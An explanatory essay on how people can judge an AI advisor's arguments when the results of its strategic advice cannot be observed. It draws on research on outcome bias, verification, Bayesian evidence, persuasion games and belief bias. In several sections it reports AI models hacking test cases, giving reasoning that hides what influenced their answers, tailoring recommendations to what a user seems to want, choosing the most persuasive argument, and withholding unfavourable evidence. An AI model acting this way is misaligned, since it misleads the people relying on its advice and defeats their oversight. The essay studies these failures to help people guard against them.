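# Judging an AI's arguments when the results of its advice cannot be observed

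## Why would anyone judge an AI's reasoning instead of its results?

Strategic advice recommends what to do in a large, uncertain and often unrepeatable situation, such as which market a firm should enter or which policy a government should adopt. People can judge the advice by what happens after someone follows it, which is an outcome check, or by whether the advisor's reasons are sound, which is an argument check. AI systems now give strategic advice, and for much of it the outcome check comes too late or provides too little evidence, so people are left with the argument check. How far they should rely on it is partly a question of probability and partly one of psychology, and researchers increasingly study it by experiment.

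According to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025), an AI system was to become an advisory member of the United Arab Emirates Cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies in January 2026. By September 2026 the Cabinet had thirty-two AI advisors. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* describes how they assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter and present recommendations.

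Suppose an advisor of this kind told a government to hand part of its probation service, which supervises offenders in the community, to private companies and pay them according to how few of those offenders reoffend. Britain's Ministry of Justice did this in 2014, with no AI involved. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that the £3.7 billion reform gave low- and medium-risk cases to 21 companies, quickly and without a pilot. Data on reoffending took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the figures to any one company. Slightly fewer offenders reoffended, but those who did committed 22% more offences each, which more than cancelled the gain.

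A cabinet that wanted to grade its advisor on these results would have no data for two years. After that, it could compare results before and after the change, but the comparison would also reflect every other change in policing, sentencing and the economy over the same period. Without a pilot, it could not compare a group under the new system with a similar group under the old one. And if the advice was bad, the harm would already have happened. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million, and the extra offences harmed people.

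The results had some value because they helped to discredit a reform that the ministry had expected to bring £10.4 billion in benefits. But Gilbert thinks anyone working in the field could have explained the failure beforehand, because the contracts paid for a result that nobody could adequately measure. Identifying that problem in advance is an argument check. The problem is easier to see twelve years later, though probation staff did object before the reform went ahead.

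### Good decisions that turn out badly

Even a quick, clear result can mislead because of luck. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. If 70 is the life expectancy of those who survive the operation, having it gives him 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years on average, against 10 without it, and less pain. The operation is the better choice on these numbers, even though some patients will die from it and some who refuse it will live to 80.

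Suppose a careful advisor's recommendations succeed 70% of the time and a careless advisor's 40%. A cabinet that judges each advisor by a single result will wrongly reject the careful one 30% of the time and wrongly trust the careless one 40% of the time. A longer record would reduce these errors. If the cabinet trusted any advisor with at least eleven successes in twenty independent decisions, it would wrongly reject the careful one about 5% of the time and wrongly trust the careless one about 13% of the time. But no country reorganises its probation service twenty times, and one probation reform, one port and one trade treaty are hard to treat as repeated trials of the same thing.

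People still tend to let the result affect how they judge a decision, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), and reminded them to judge the quality of the thinking. The physician's decision to operate on the heart patient scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across 140 pairs of ratings for cases that differed only in their outcome, the students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of pairs and higher after a failure in 9%. The design probably understated the effect, because the students saw both versions of each case and many said they had remembered and repeated their earlier answer.

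A much larger replication suggests the same. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Most participants thought the result ought to count. The 44 who thought it should not still rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96), though that is a small group judging a single scenario.

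A sensible judge still considers results. The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the decision. Evaluators outside the laboratory usually know less than the person who decided, and then a bad result is some evidence that the decision rested on bad information or poor thinking. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially appropriate evidence when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators about what they knew. A cabinet with an AI advisor may well be in that position, since the advisor has read far more than the ministers have and they cannot be sure what its goals are. Being unable to check results is therefore a real loss, even though knowing them can bias judgment.

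### Why checking works for proofs and code

A common argument that people can stay safely in charge of very capable AI systems is that people can check the systems' work even when they could not have done it themselves. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, made this one of the main arguments of *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), using the slogan "evaluation is easier than generation".

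Formal proofs offer about the strongest case for judging an AI's reasoning instead of its results. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2023) describes a scheme in which a person writes a specification, and a powerful AI then builds a tool together with a proof that the tool meets it. The proof may be far too long for any human to follow, but a checking program as short as 350 lines of Python can go through it step by step. People then have to trust only the checker, not the AI. However, the checker cannot establish that the person wrote the right specification.

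Code is nearly as easy to check. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers may need years to build a website like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Programmers can also test a program on inputs for which they already know the right output. An AI can sometimes pass such tests without properly doing the task. Leike's 2026 follow-up, *Alignment is not solved*, mentions that the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 "loves hacking test cases". Still, a programmer who suspects this can write more tests and get the results within minutes.

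Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to check, and therefore easy to train an AI on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, a checker can handle many solutions at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions as well as sort them into right and wrong. The probation reform does badly on all five. Officials could dispute whether fewer reoffenders committing more offences each was progress, the data took two years, the country tried only one solution, other influences affected the figures, and there was nothing to rank the reform against. Wei's example of a task that is hard to check is a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population.

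Leike thought the principle applied well beyond mathematics and cited academic peer review as evidence. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it perhaps 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of submissions at random would still agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Reviewers can also share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

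Another of Leike's examples seems closer to strategic advice. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test what is in the bottle and can only take the pills and see how they feel, so low-quality products often flood the market. Leike also left open two questions that bear on strategy. Work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work, and nobody knows how much easier it is to check work than to produce it when there is no feedback from the real world. He suggested that reviewing code that is too dangerous to run could be harder than rewriting it from scratch.

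*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* takes a more hopeful view. The essay discusses AI systems that would answer questions such as which public companies should fire their chief executives. It accepts that strategy is harder to verify than a mathematical proof, but lists several partial checks. One can score an AI's forecasts, have it play strategy-heavy games such as *Civilization 5*, test its arguments for consistency and factual accuracy, and demand detailed justification for surprising claims. The forecasts and games measure results on other tasks, which give some evidence of the AI's general ability. The remaining checks, which can help someone decide whether to follow a particular recommendation, mostly involve scrutinizing the argument for it.

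### Judging the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a name for work in this position. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" for work that people cannot evaluate by experiment or formal proof before they have to rely on it, so that they are left with thinking about it and arguing. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate. A forecast about the next thirty years does have a true answer, but not one that is available when somebody has to act on it. Business strategy comes close to this: whether it made money is measurable eventually, but such results take a long time and there are few of them. Carlsmith thinks that human judgement provides some signal in conceptual domains and that they have seen progress. He also finds the track record weak beside that of the sciences, with disagreements that persist and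 are hard to resolve. (A related label, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", covers work with no clear criteria of success on which human judgement is systematically flawed.)

A minister judging an AI's recommendation might be judging its conclusion, the argument for it, the process that produced both, or the result, and these are easy to confuse. In the probation example, the conclusion is "pay private companies by results". The argument is the case the AI writes for it, perhaps that companies with money at stake will find out what stops people reoffending. The process is whatever produced the conclusion and argument, that is, the model's training, the material it read, the computation inside it and any aims it may have. The result is what happens to reoffending. An AI can argue poorly for a good conclusion, and acting on a good conclusion can still turn out badly, as with the operation that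 kills the patient.

People most often confuse the argument with the process, because an AI's written reasons look like a record of how it reached its answer, though they may not be. Carlsmith cites work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on a model's internal circuits, which found a case where the model worked backwards to decide what false answer to give, but its written reasoning did not faithfully reflect this. Checking an argument can reveal a false premise or a gap in the logic, but it cannot by itself establish that the AI reached its answer for the reasons it gave.

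Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating work. Output-focused evaluation means examining the work itself, as when a physicist reads a string theory textbook and tries to follow its claims. Process-focused evaluation means considering where the work came from, including the authors' reputation and the peer review. Checking an AI's argument is output-focused, since the argument is part of what the AI produces, but in practice it also relies on assumptions about the process. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who hears a suspect, Bob, give a detailed and consistent alibi. The detective believes it partly because of the detail and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could easily invent one, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence.

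Carlsmith's other example is an employer who reviews an employee's code. The review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that the employee has hidden on purpose. It works as long as the employer has other reasons to think the employee isn't hiding any. People often have many such reasons to trust human colleagues. Carlsmith expects them to be harder to find with AIs, which makes reading the output more important even as it becomes more difficult.

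An argument's persuasiveness is how likely it is to make its reader accept the conclusion. An argument is sound if its premises are true and support the conclusion as strongly as claimed. The argument for the bypass operation can be sound even though some patients die, because its conclusion is only that the odds are favourable. A factual conclusion is right if it is true, and a recommendation is right if it was the best bet given what anyone could have known at the time.

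Discrimination is a judge's ability to accept right conclusions more often than wrong ones. A minister who approves 90 of every 100 right recommendations discriminates poorly if she also approves 85 of every 100 wrong ones. Her colleague who approves 60 of every 100 right recommendations and 20 of every 100 wrong ones turns down more good advice, but his approval is much stronger evidence that a recommendation is right. The likelihood ratio, which is the first rate divided by the second, measures the strength of that evidence. It is about 1.06 for her and 3 for him.

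Judges' opinions also shape the AI itself, because developers often train models on them. In approval training, people or other AI systems rate or compare a model's answers, and the training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early success, needed only about 50,000 comparisons. This training rewards sound arguments for right conclusions if the judges can tell good answers from bad ones, but otherwise it also rewards whatever else persuades them. Leike, who helped develop RLHF, expected even while defending it that models would at some point learn to fool their human evaluators.

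## How much should a convincing argument change your mind?

When an AI's argument for a policy convinces a minister, the fact that she was convinced is evidence about whether the policy is right. The strength of that evidence depends on her likelihood ratio, which is how often arguments for right conclusions convince her divided by how often arguments for wrong ones do.

Suppose an AI gives a user 200 recommendations, 100 right and 100 wrong. If 80% of the arguments for the right ones convince her and 40% of the arguments for the wrong ones do, she accepts 80 right recommendations and 40 wrong ones. Two thirds of what she accepts is right, so a convincing argument should raise her confidence that a recommendation is right from 50% to 67%. If the rates are 90% and 80%, she accepts 90 right and 80 wrong, and her confidence should rise only to 53%.

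The odds that a recommendation is right are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after you hear an argument equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The starting odds can matter more than the argument. If only one recommendation in ten is right, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a likelihood ratio of 2 raises them to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. So if most plans of some kind are bad, a convincing argument for one of them can still leave it more likely wrong than right.

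An argument's failure to convince is also evidence. The minister is convinced by 90% of right recommendations and 80% of wrong ones, so out of 100 of each, she rejects 10 right ones and 20 wrong ones. When she rejects a recommendation, her confidence in it should therefore fall from 50% to 33%. Her doubts are more informative than her agreement because most arguments convince her, whether or not the recommendation is right.

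She does not know these rates. To count the wrong arguments that have convinced her, she would need to know which recommendations were wrong, but she cannot observe their outcomes. She also cannot safely use rates measured elsewhere, since they depend on the subject, the reader and the advisor. An advisor that writes more persuasively about everything can raise both rates and bring their ratio closer to 1, and approval training may have the same effect.

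### Choosing the argument that works

The calculation changes if the AI can choose among several arguments. Suppose any one argument for a wrong conclusion has a 20% chance of convincing the minister, and the AI can draft ten and give her the one that will work best. The chance that all ten would fail is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one would convince her is about 89%.

Arguments for right conclusions also benefit from selection, but they have less room to improve. If each has a 40% chance of convincing her, the best of ten works 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 2 to about 1.1, so a convincing argument raises her confidence from 50% to 53% instead of 67%.

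These figures assume that the ten arguments succeed or fail independently. But a minister who distrusts private contractors may reject all ten arguments for hiring them, and if the arguments always succeed or fail together, ten are no better than one. The AI also has to know which argument will work, though a model that has read her speeches and past decisions may have a fair idea. Selection can also help, since any careful writer drops weak arguments. The ratio falls when the AI selects for what convinces the minister and rises when it selects for what is true, but she sees only the chosen argument, which looks much the same in both cases.

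### Long arguments

The case for the British probation contracts depended on several things all being true. The companies had to care enough about the payments to change how they worked. They had to know, or discover, what stops people reoffending, and have enough time with each offender to do it. The ministry had to be able to measure each company's effect.

If an argument depends on ten steps, each 95% likely to hold and independent of the others, the chance that they all hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A reader who agrees with each step as she comes to it may finish far more confident than that. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, she would need to be about 99.5% sure of every step.

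If an argument has ten independent steps, each 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. The steps of a real argument are rarely independent, though. The chance can be as high as 95% if they all depend on one doubtful assumption, and it falls to 50% if no two steps are ever wrong together. A conclusion can also be right when the argument for it is flawed. If half of the conclusions of flawed arguments are right anyway, a 60% chance that every step is right makes the conclusion about 80% likely.

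How much an argument should change your mind also depends on whether its reasons form a chain or support the conclusion separately. If two independent reasons are each 60% likely to hold and either is enough alone, there is an 84% chance that at least one holds. If the conclusion needs both, the chance is 36%. An advisor can also spread an argument over so many steps that nobody can find the bad one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

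### Refusing to be moved

If the likelihood ratio is 1, a convincing argument is no evidence. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) defends people who treat arguments this way. A friend of his in business had complained that he could not find recruits with the basic skill of believing arguments, which meant accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander thinks most people are better off without that skill.

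Alexander's main example is his own reading of Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. Velikovsky seemed obviously right to him, then a rebuttal did, then the reply to the rebuttal. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who all had apparently overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. He concluded that, in ancient history, his feeling of conviction was not a reliable guide to the truth, so he should ignore it and go along with the archaeologists.

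A minister can run the same test on herself by asking the AI for its best case for a plan and its best case against, and judging each separately. If both convince her, she knows without waiting for any result that she has accepted at least one wrong conclusion. Suppose she does this for 100 plans, and exactly one side is right each time. If she accepts 170 of the 200 arguments, at least 70 of them must have wrong conclusions, because only 100 of the conclusions were right. Her likelihood ratio is then at most 100/70, or 1.43, so a convincing argument should never raise her confidence in a conclusion from 50% to more than 59%. The test works only if the AI argues equally hard on both sides. It also can't show that she is a good judge, since someone who accepted 100 of the 200 arguments might have accepted all the right ones, or half the right ones and half the wrong ones.

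One objection to Alexander's policy is that few people have a ratio of exactly 1, so most would throw away information by following it. Suppose a minister is convinced by the arguments for 80% of right recommendations and 40% of wrong ones. If half of all recommendations are right, she makes the right call 70% of the time by going by the argument and can do no better than 50% by ignoring it. The policy does better where most new ideas are bad. If one recommendation in ten is right, she is correct 90% of the time by rejecting everything and only 62% by following the convincing arguments. Even then, a convincing argument should raise her confidence in a plan from 10% to 18%, which may be too little to justify adopting the plan but enough to justify a pilot.

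Another objection is that a person who ignores arguments needs something else to rely on. People can defer to professors on ancient history, but there may be no settled expert opinion on a new strategic question. If the minister ignores the AI, she keeps the existing policy, which may also be wrong. A society that followed Alexander's advice would also never correct a mistaken consensus. Alexander grants this, and is glad that some people are still willing to follow arguments to strange conclusions.

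Some readers also think the policy fits only a limited range of questions. Both sides tend to have convincing arguments on distant and abstract matters, whereas in ordinary life people can usually check for themselves. That seems right, but much strategic advice is about distant and abstract matters.

### Using the argument to judge the expert

Alexander's solution is to trust people who know more, so an outsider needs a way to identify them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot become an expert before having to decide. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments of the experts' expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

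He distinguishes two ways in which an argument can justify belief. In direct argumentative justification, the listener has good reason to believe the premises and to think that they support the conclusion. This is hard for a novice because many of the premises are "esoteric", meaning that they belong to the field and the novice cannot verify them from personal knowledge. The novice also cannot easily tell how strongly the premises support the conclusion. For example, an AI that recommended payment by results might cite foreign trials of similar contracts. A minister could confirm that the trials took place but might be unable to tell whether their results would apply to probation.

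In indirect argumentative justification, the listener infers from how an expert argues that this expert probably knows more, and so is probably right. In Goldman's example, one expert in a debate offers a rebuttal to every point the other makes, while the other never rebuts anything. The novice cannot judge the rebuttals but can see this pattern, which superior knowledge would plausibly explain. Goldman also considers quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, but finds this sign problematic because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply that way too.

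When a minister has only one AI advisor, its fluency and its success at rebutting objections are both weak evidence that it is right. Fluency is almost useless, because a language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. Rebuttals require an opponent, and if the minister is the only one, the AI's success shows that it knows more than she does, which she probably assumed already. Even when two experts debate, a novice can count the rebuttals more easily than she can judge whether each one answers the point.

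Agreement among advisors may be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose one expert is twice as likely to endorse a right claim as a wrong one, a likelihood ratio of 2. If a second expert investigates separately and endorses 80% of right claims and 40% of wrong ones, their agreement has a ratio of 4, which raises a 50% probability to 80%. But if the second expert follows the first 80% of the time whether the claim is right or wrong, the ratio stays at 2. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A second copy of the same AI model is probably closer to this than to an independent expert, since it learned from the same material and is likely to make many of the same mistakes.

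Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. In 2001 an ordinary person could not say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right in advance evidently knows something. Much strategic advice can never be checked this way. For example, an ordinary person will never be able to observe what would have happened to reoffending without the contracts.

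### When other people can recognise the right answer

Social psychologists have studied when a person who has the right answer can bring a group round to it. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis proposed four conditions that make an answer "demonstrable":

- The group agrees on a system, such as algebra, for solving the problem.
- It has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
- Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
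- A member who can solve it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, place algebra problems near the most demonstrable end of a scale and mock jury decisions near the least demonstrable end. *The more the merrier?* explains that a group is likely to solve a highly demonstrable problem if even one member can, because those who failed still recognise the solution when they see it. On a less demonstrable problem they may not recognise it, and the majority can stay wrong. A review of this research in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children’s preference for small group discussion* adds that the strength of the argument, not the speaker's confidence, predicts whether the majority changes its mind.

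An expert can sometimes settle one part of a difficult question with a demonstration that non-experts can follow. During the inquiry into the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman clamped a piece of the rubber used in the shuttle's booster seals and put it in ice water. When he released it, it stayed compressed for a while. People could see that a cold seal might fail to close a gap, even if they didn't understand rocket engineering.

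A machine-checked proof is the limiting case, where checking the argument is enough to establish the theorem. If the checker accepted every good proof and one bad proof in a million, acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of a million and would raise the probability of a claim from 1% to 99.99%. Choosing the most persuasive of ten bad proofs would not help an AI get one accepted, though the AI might find a bug in the checker.

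Strategic advice usually meets only the last of the four conditions, because an AI has plenty of ability and time to explain itself. Ministers may disagree about what would count as success, the information may not exist, and people who could not have devised a good plan may be unable to recognise one. Parts of the argument can still be demonstrable. Anyone can check a sum, and an official can show that a contract pays for something nobody will be able to measure. These checks are better at finding flaws than at confirming a plan, because one demonstrable flaw can defeat the argument, but demonstrating some steps doesn't show that the rest are right.

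### Sceptical readers and one-sided evidence

Economists have a more hopeful result about advisors who want to persuade. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model costs less over its lifetime than some competitors. The chart may be accurate, but the salesman chose which competitors to include. Economists study such cases as "persuasion games", in which sellers can withhold information but whatever they provide is verifiable.

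A sceptical buyer can sometimes get all the information out of a seller who can withhold evidence but not fake it. Suppose furnaces vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and each seller can show a genuine test certificate or say nothing. If buyers assume that an uncertified furnace is average, at 50, every seller with a better one will show the certificate. The remaining furnaces then average 25, so sellers with anything above 25 now want to show theirs too. This continues until only sellers of the worst furnaces have no reason to disclose. A buyer who assumes that any uncertified furnace is of the lowest quality therefore learns the quality of every furnace, even though every seller wants to make a sale.

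*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) examines what a decision maker needs when relying on advisors who have a stake in the decision. Competition between advisors may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and knows which variables are relevant and what the advisor wants. If the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough, although advisors with sufficiently opposed interests can partly make up for these weaknesses.

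Strategic advice from an AI can fail all of these conditions, starting with the assumption that its claims are verifiable. A minister can check that a study exists, but not that reoffending will fall as forecast.

A minister may also not know what evidence is missing. Suppose there are twenty studies of payment by results, and the AI cites only the eight favourable ones. If she knows there are twenty, she can ask about the other twelve or assume they were unfavourable. If she has no idea how many exist, the eight may look like strong support, even after she checks every citation and finds it accurate.

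She also does not know what the AI's training has led it to aim for, so she cannot tell which way to correct for what it may have left out. If it favours private contracts, she should suspect that it left out evidence against them. If it tends to tell her what she wants to hear, she should suspect that it left out whatever she would dislike, which might be evidence for the contracts. If it was only trying to be brief, an omission means little.

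People may also lack the sophistication to allow for what an argument leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback, which someone facing a one-off decision does not get.

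Escudé (2023) models a sender who investigates in secret and then reports the findings, with limited ability to misreport them. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and still learns everything the sender discovered, but not what the sender never looked into. This limit matters for an AI that does its own research, because the AI largely decides what to look into.

When a reader can only approve or reject a plan, an advisor may withhold information even if the evidence is verifiable and the reader is shrewd. Suppose half of an advisor's plans would each benefit the country by 3 units and the other half would each harm it by 1. If the advisor truthfully says only that each plan will do one or the other, the reader expects an average gain of 1 and approves them all, including the harmful ones. She does better if she refuses to approve any plan until the advisor says which kind it is. Ministers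 can often do this by requiring the AI to list every relevant study it found and treating any gap as evidence against the plan.

### If the stated reasons are not the real ones

Researchers call a model's stated reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and have found many cases where it does not.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions that included a hint about the answer. When the hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

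*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether models depend on the steps they write down by removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changes. The study covered 16 models on simple tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text and solving school mathematics problems. General-purpose models depended on fewer than 18% of their steps, though some models trained to reason by reinforcement learning depended on theirs more. The low figure may partly reflect how easy the tasks were, because a capable model can solve many such problems without writing anything down, or fill in a missing sentence from the others. Von Arx and Deng of METR, which evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative despite such findings, particularly when the problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out its steps.

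*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) finds that estimates of how faithful models are vary with the classifier researchers use to decide whether a piece of reasoning is faithful. Reasoning models also write a "thinking" text before the answer that the user reads, so there may be two sets of reasons to compare. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two differ in models whose weights anyone can download. A minister who reads only the final answer could miss an influence that the thinking text mentions.

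Unfaithfulness to the AI's actual reasoning does not matter if the reader can check the whole argument. A valid proof establishes its theorem however the AI found it, and the same goes for any argument that gives the reader what Goldman calls direct justification.

How an AI reached its conclusion matters a great deal when a minister is relying on its competence for the parts of its argument she cannot check. Suppose it recommends private probation contracts because her question showed that she liked them, and then writes a case about incentives. It would have written an equally good case for the opposite policy if she had seemed to prefer that. The quality of the writing is then no evidence that the AI weighed the options well, and it chose any sound points because they fit a conclusion it had already reached.

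The minister can test whether the AI's recommendation depends on what she seems to want, even if she doesn't know which policy is right. Officials could ask the AI the same question in several fresh conversations, keeping the facts the same but suggesting in some that she favours the contracts and in others that she opposes them. If the recommendation follows her apparent preference, something other than the stated argument is producing it. If the recommendation stays the same, the test rules out only this one influence.

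## Can people tell a sound argument from a fluent wrong one?

Because a minister cannot tell how often wrong arguments have convinced her, the evidence comes from psychology experiments that use questions with known answers. People do fairly well when an argument contains everything they need to judge it. They do much worse when it depends on facts they cannot check or concepts they don't know, as strategic advice usually does.

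### When the right argument wins

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think people are better at evaluating arguments than at producing them. When people produce an argument, they look for reasons to support what they already think, and often settle for weak ones. In an interview with ProSocial World (2018), Mercier and Sperber called the evaluation of other people's arguments "much more objective and demanding". Mercier expects reasoning to work best when people disagree, because they then spend more of their effort evaluating arguments.

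*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Forty-two students in Paris answered three such puzzles and, after each, read an argument from an earlier participant. Students changed their minds in 18 of the 40 cases where they had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one, and in none of the 35 cases where they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

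This comparison may overstate how well people judge arguments, because anyone who had solved the puzzle already had a reason to reject the wrong argument. A later experiment comes closer to the minister's position. It used a puzzle in which Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

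Fifty people who had given the usual wrong answer read an argument for each side, and 21 of them (42%) switched to the right one. Another group was asked whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which is impossible to tell, and read the same two arguments. Only one of the 26 who had answered correctly (4%) changed her mind. The same argument was therefore about eleven times as likely to persuade people when its conclusion was right, which is a very good likelihood ratio. But the sample was small, and people could probably see easily that the argument did not fit the altered question.

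A person with the right answer can also persuade a majority who are wrong. When 98 Swiss students tried the original puzzle about Paul, Linda and Patrick, 22% of those in the analysis solved it alone and 63% gave the right answer after discussing it in groups of three to five. All 11 groups that included someone with the right answer adopted it. In five of them, that person had to persuade colleagues who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four, the most confident member had started out wrong. The discussion itself seems to matter. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that the right answer to a counterintuitive problem spread through large groups when people could argue about it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

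But even when shown a short, complete and correct argument, more than half of the people who had the puzzles wrong usually stayed wrong. A confident person can also persuade others to accept a wrong answer. Trouche and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer.

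The right answer also has less of an advantage when people lack the concepts to understand it. In an older experiment that Trouche and colleagues discuss, 13-year-olds did worse on a physics problem after talking it over. The problem depended on the difference between ordinary and angular speed, which they had probably never learned, so the wrong answer may have had the more sensible arguments. A minister would be in a similar position if an AI's case for probation contracts depended on a statistical method she had never heard of.

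According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, group discussion helps most when people share incentives but disagree. A minister cannot be sure that her AI advisor shares her aims, and an advisor that tends to tell her what she wants to hear will not disagree with her much.

### Conclusions people already believe

People also judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 undergraduates short passages to read and asked whether a conclusion necessarily followed from each. One of the arguments, without the surrounding prose, was:

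- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, which would also be true if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things.

The students accepted 92% of the believable conclusions whether the argument was valid or invalid. When the conclusion was hard to believe, they accepted 46% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones. Their acceptance was therefore evidence of validity only when the conclusion was hard to believe, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 6. For believable conclusions, the ratio was 1.

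Accepting a believable conclusion after a bad argument can be reasonable, since the conclusion is probably true anyway, but then the argument has added nothing. If a minister already thinks that private companies are more efficient than public services, her approval of an AI's case for private probation contracts may only reflect that belief.

Researchers disagree about what causes the pattern. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an objection by Dube and colleagues, who think the apparent loss of discrimination may come from the statistical method. People might still sense the difference between a valid and an invalid argument for a believable conclusion, but set their standard so low that both pass. If so, asking people how sure they are could recover some of the lost information. The dispute matters for theories of reasoning,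 but less to a cabinet that sees only which plans the minister approves.

Discussing an argument in a group does not reliably help people spot a flaw. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) tested 239 Argentinian students on eight syllogisms, with about half working alone and half in groups of three to five. Groups were better at recognising valid arguments, accepting 69% of those with unbelievable conclusions, against 53% for individuals. But groups accepted about half of the *invalid* arguments with believable conclusions, against 39% for individuals. In a second study, with 115 students, groups again did better on valid arguments, but there was no significant difference on invalid ones. Perhaps nobody has a reason to look for the flaw if everyone in the group likes the conclusion.

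The size of the bias varies a lot. Individuals in Massolo and colleagues' first study accepted 39% of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 92% in Evans and colleagues' 1983 study. Massolo's participants, Argentinian students, had seen examples of valid and invalid arguments and read each syllogism without surrounding text. Evans and colleagues embedded the premises in passages of about 80 words, so their task was more like reading a policy memo.

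### Jargon, length and ease of reading

Irrelevant material can also make an explanation seem better. In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues gave 81 people with no training in neuroscience explanations of psychological phenomena. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, good explanations gave a mechanism, bad ones just restated the finding, and each came with or without a piece of irrelevant neuroscience. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that the neuroscience made people more satisfied with the bad explanations but didn't affect their satisfaction with the good ones, so it narrowed the gap between the two. The researchers found the same in a second study, with students taking an introductory course in cognitive neuroscience.

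Later experiments have mostly found that jargon has a mild effect on how people rate explanations. The effect seems stronger when people rate how satisfying an explanation is than when they rate how convincing it is, so satisfaction ratings may overstate how easily jargon changes minds.

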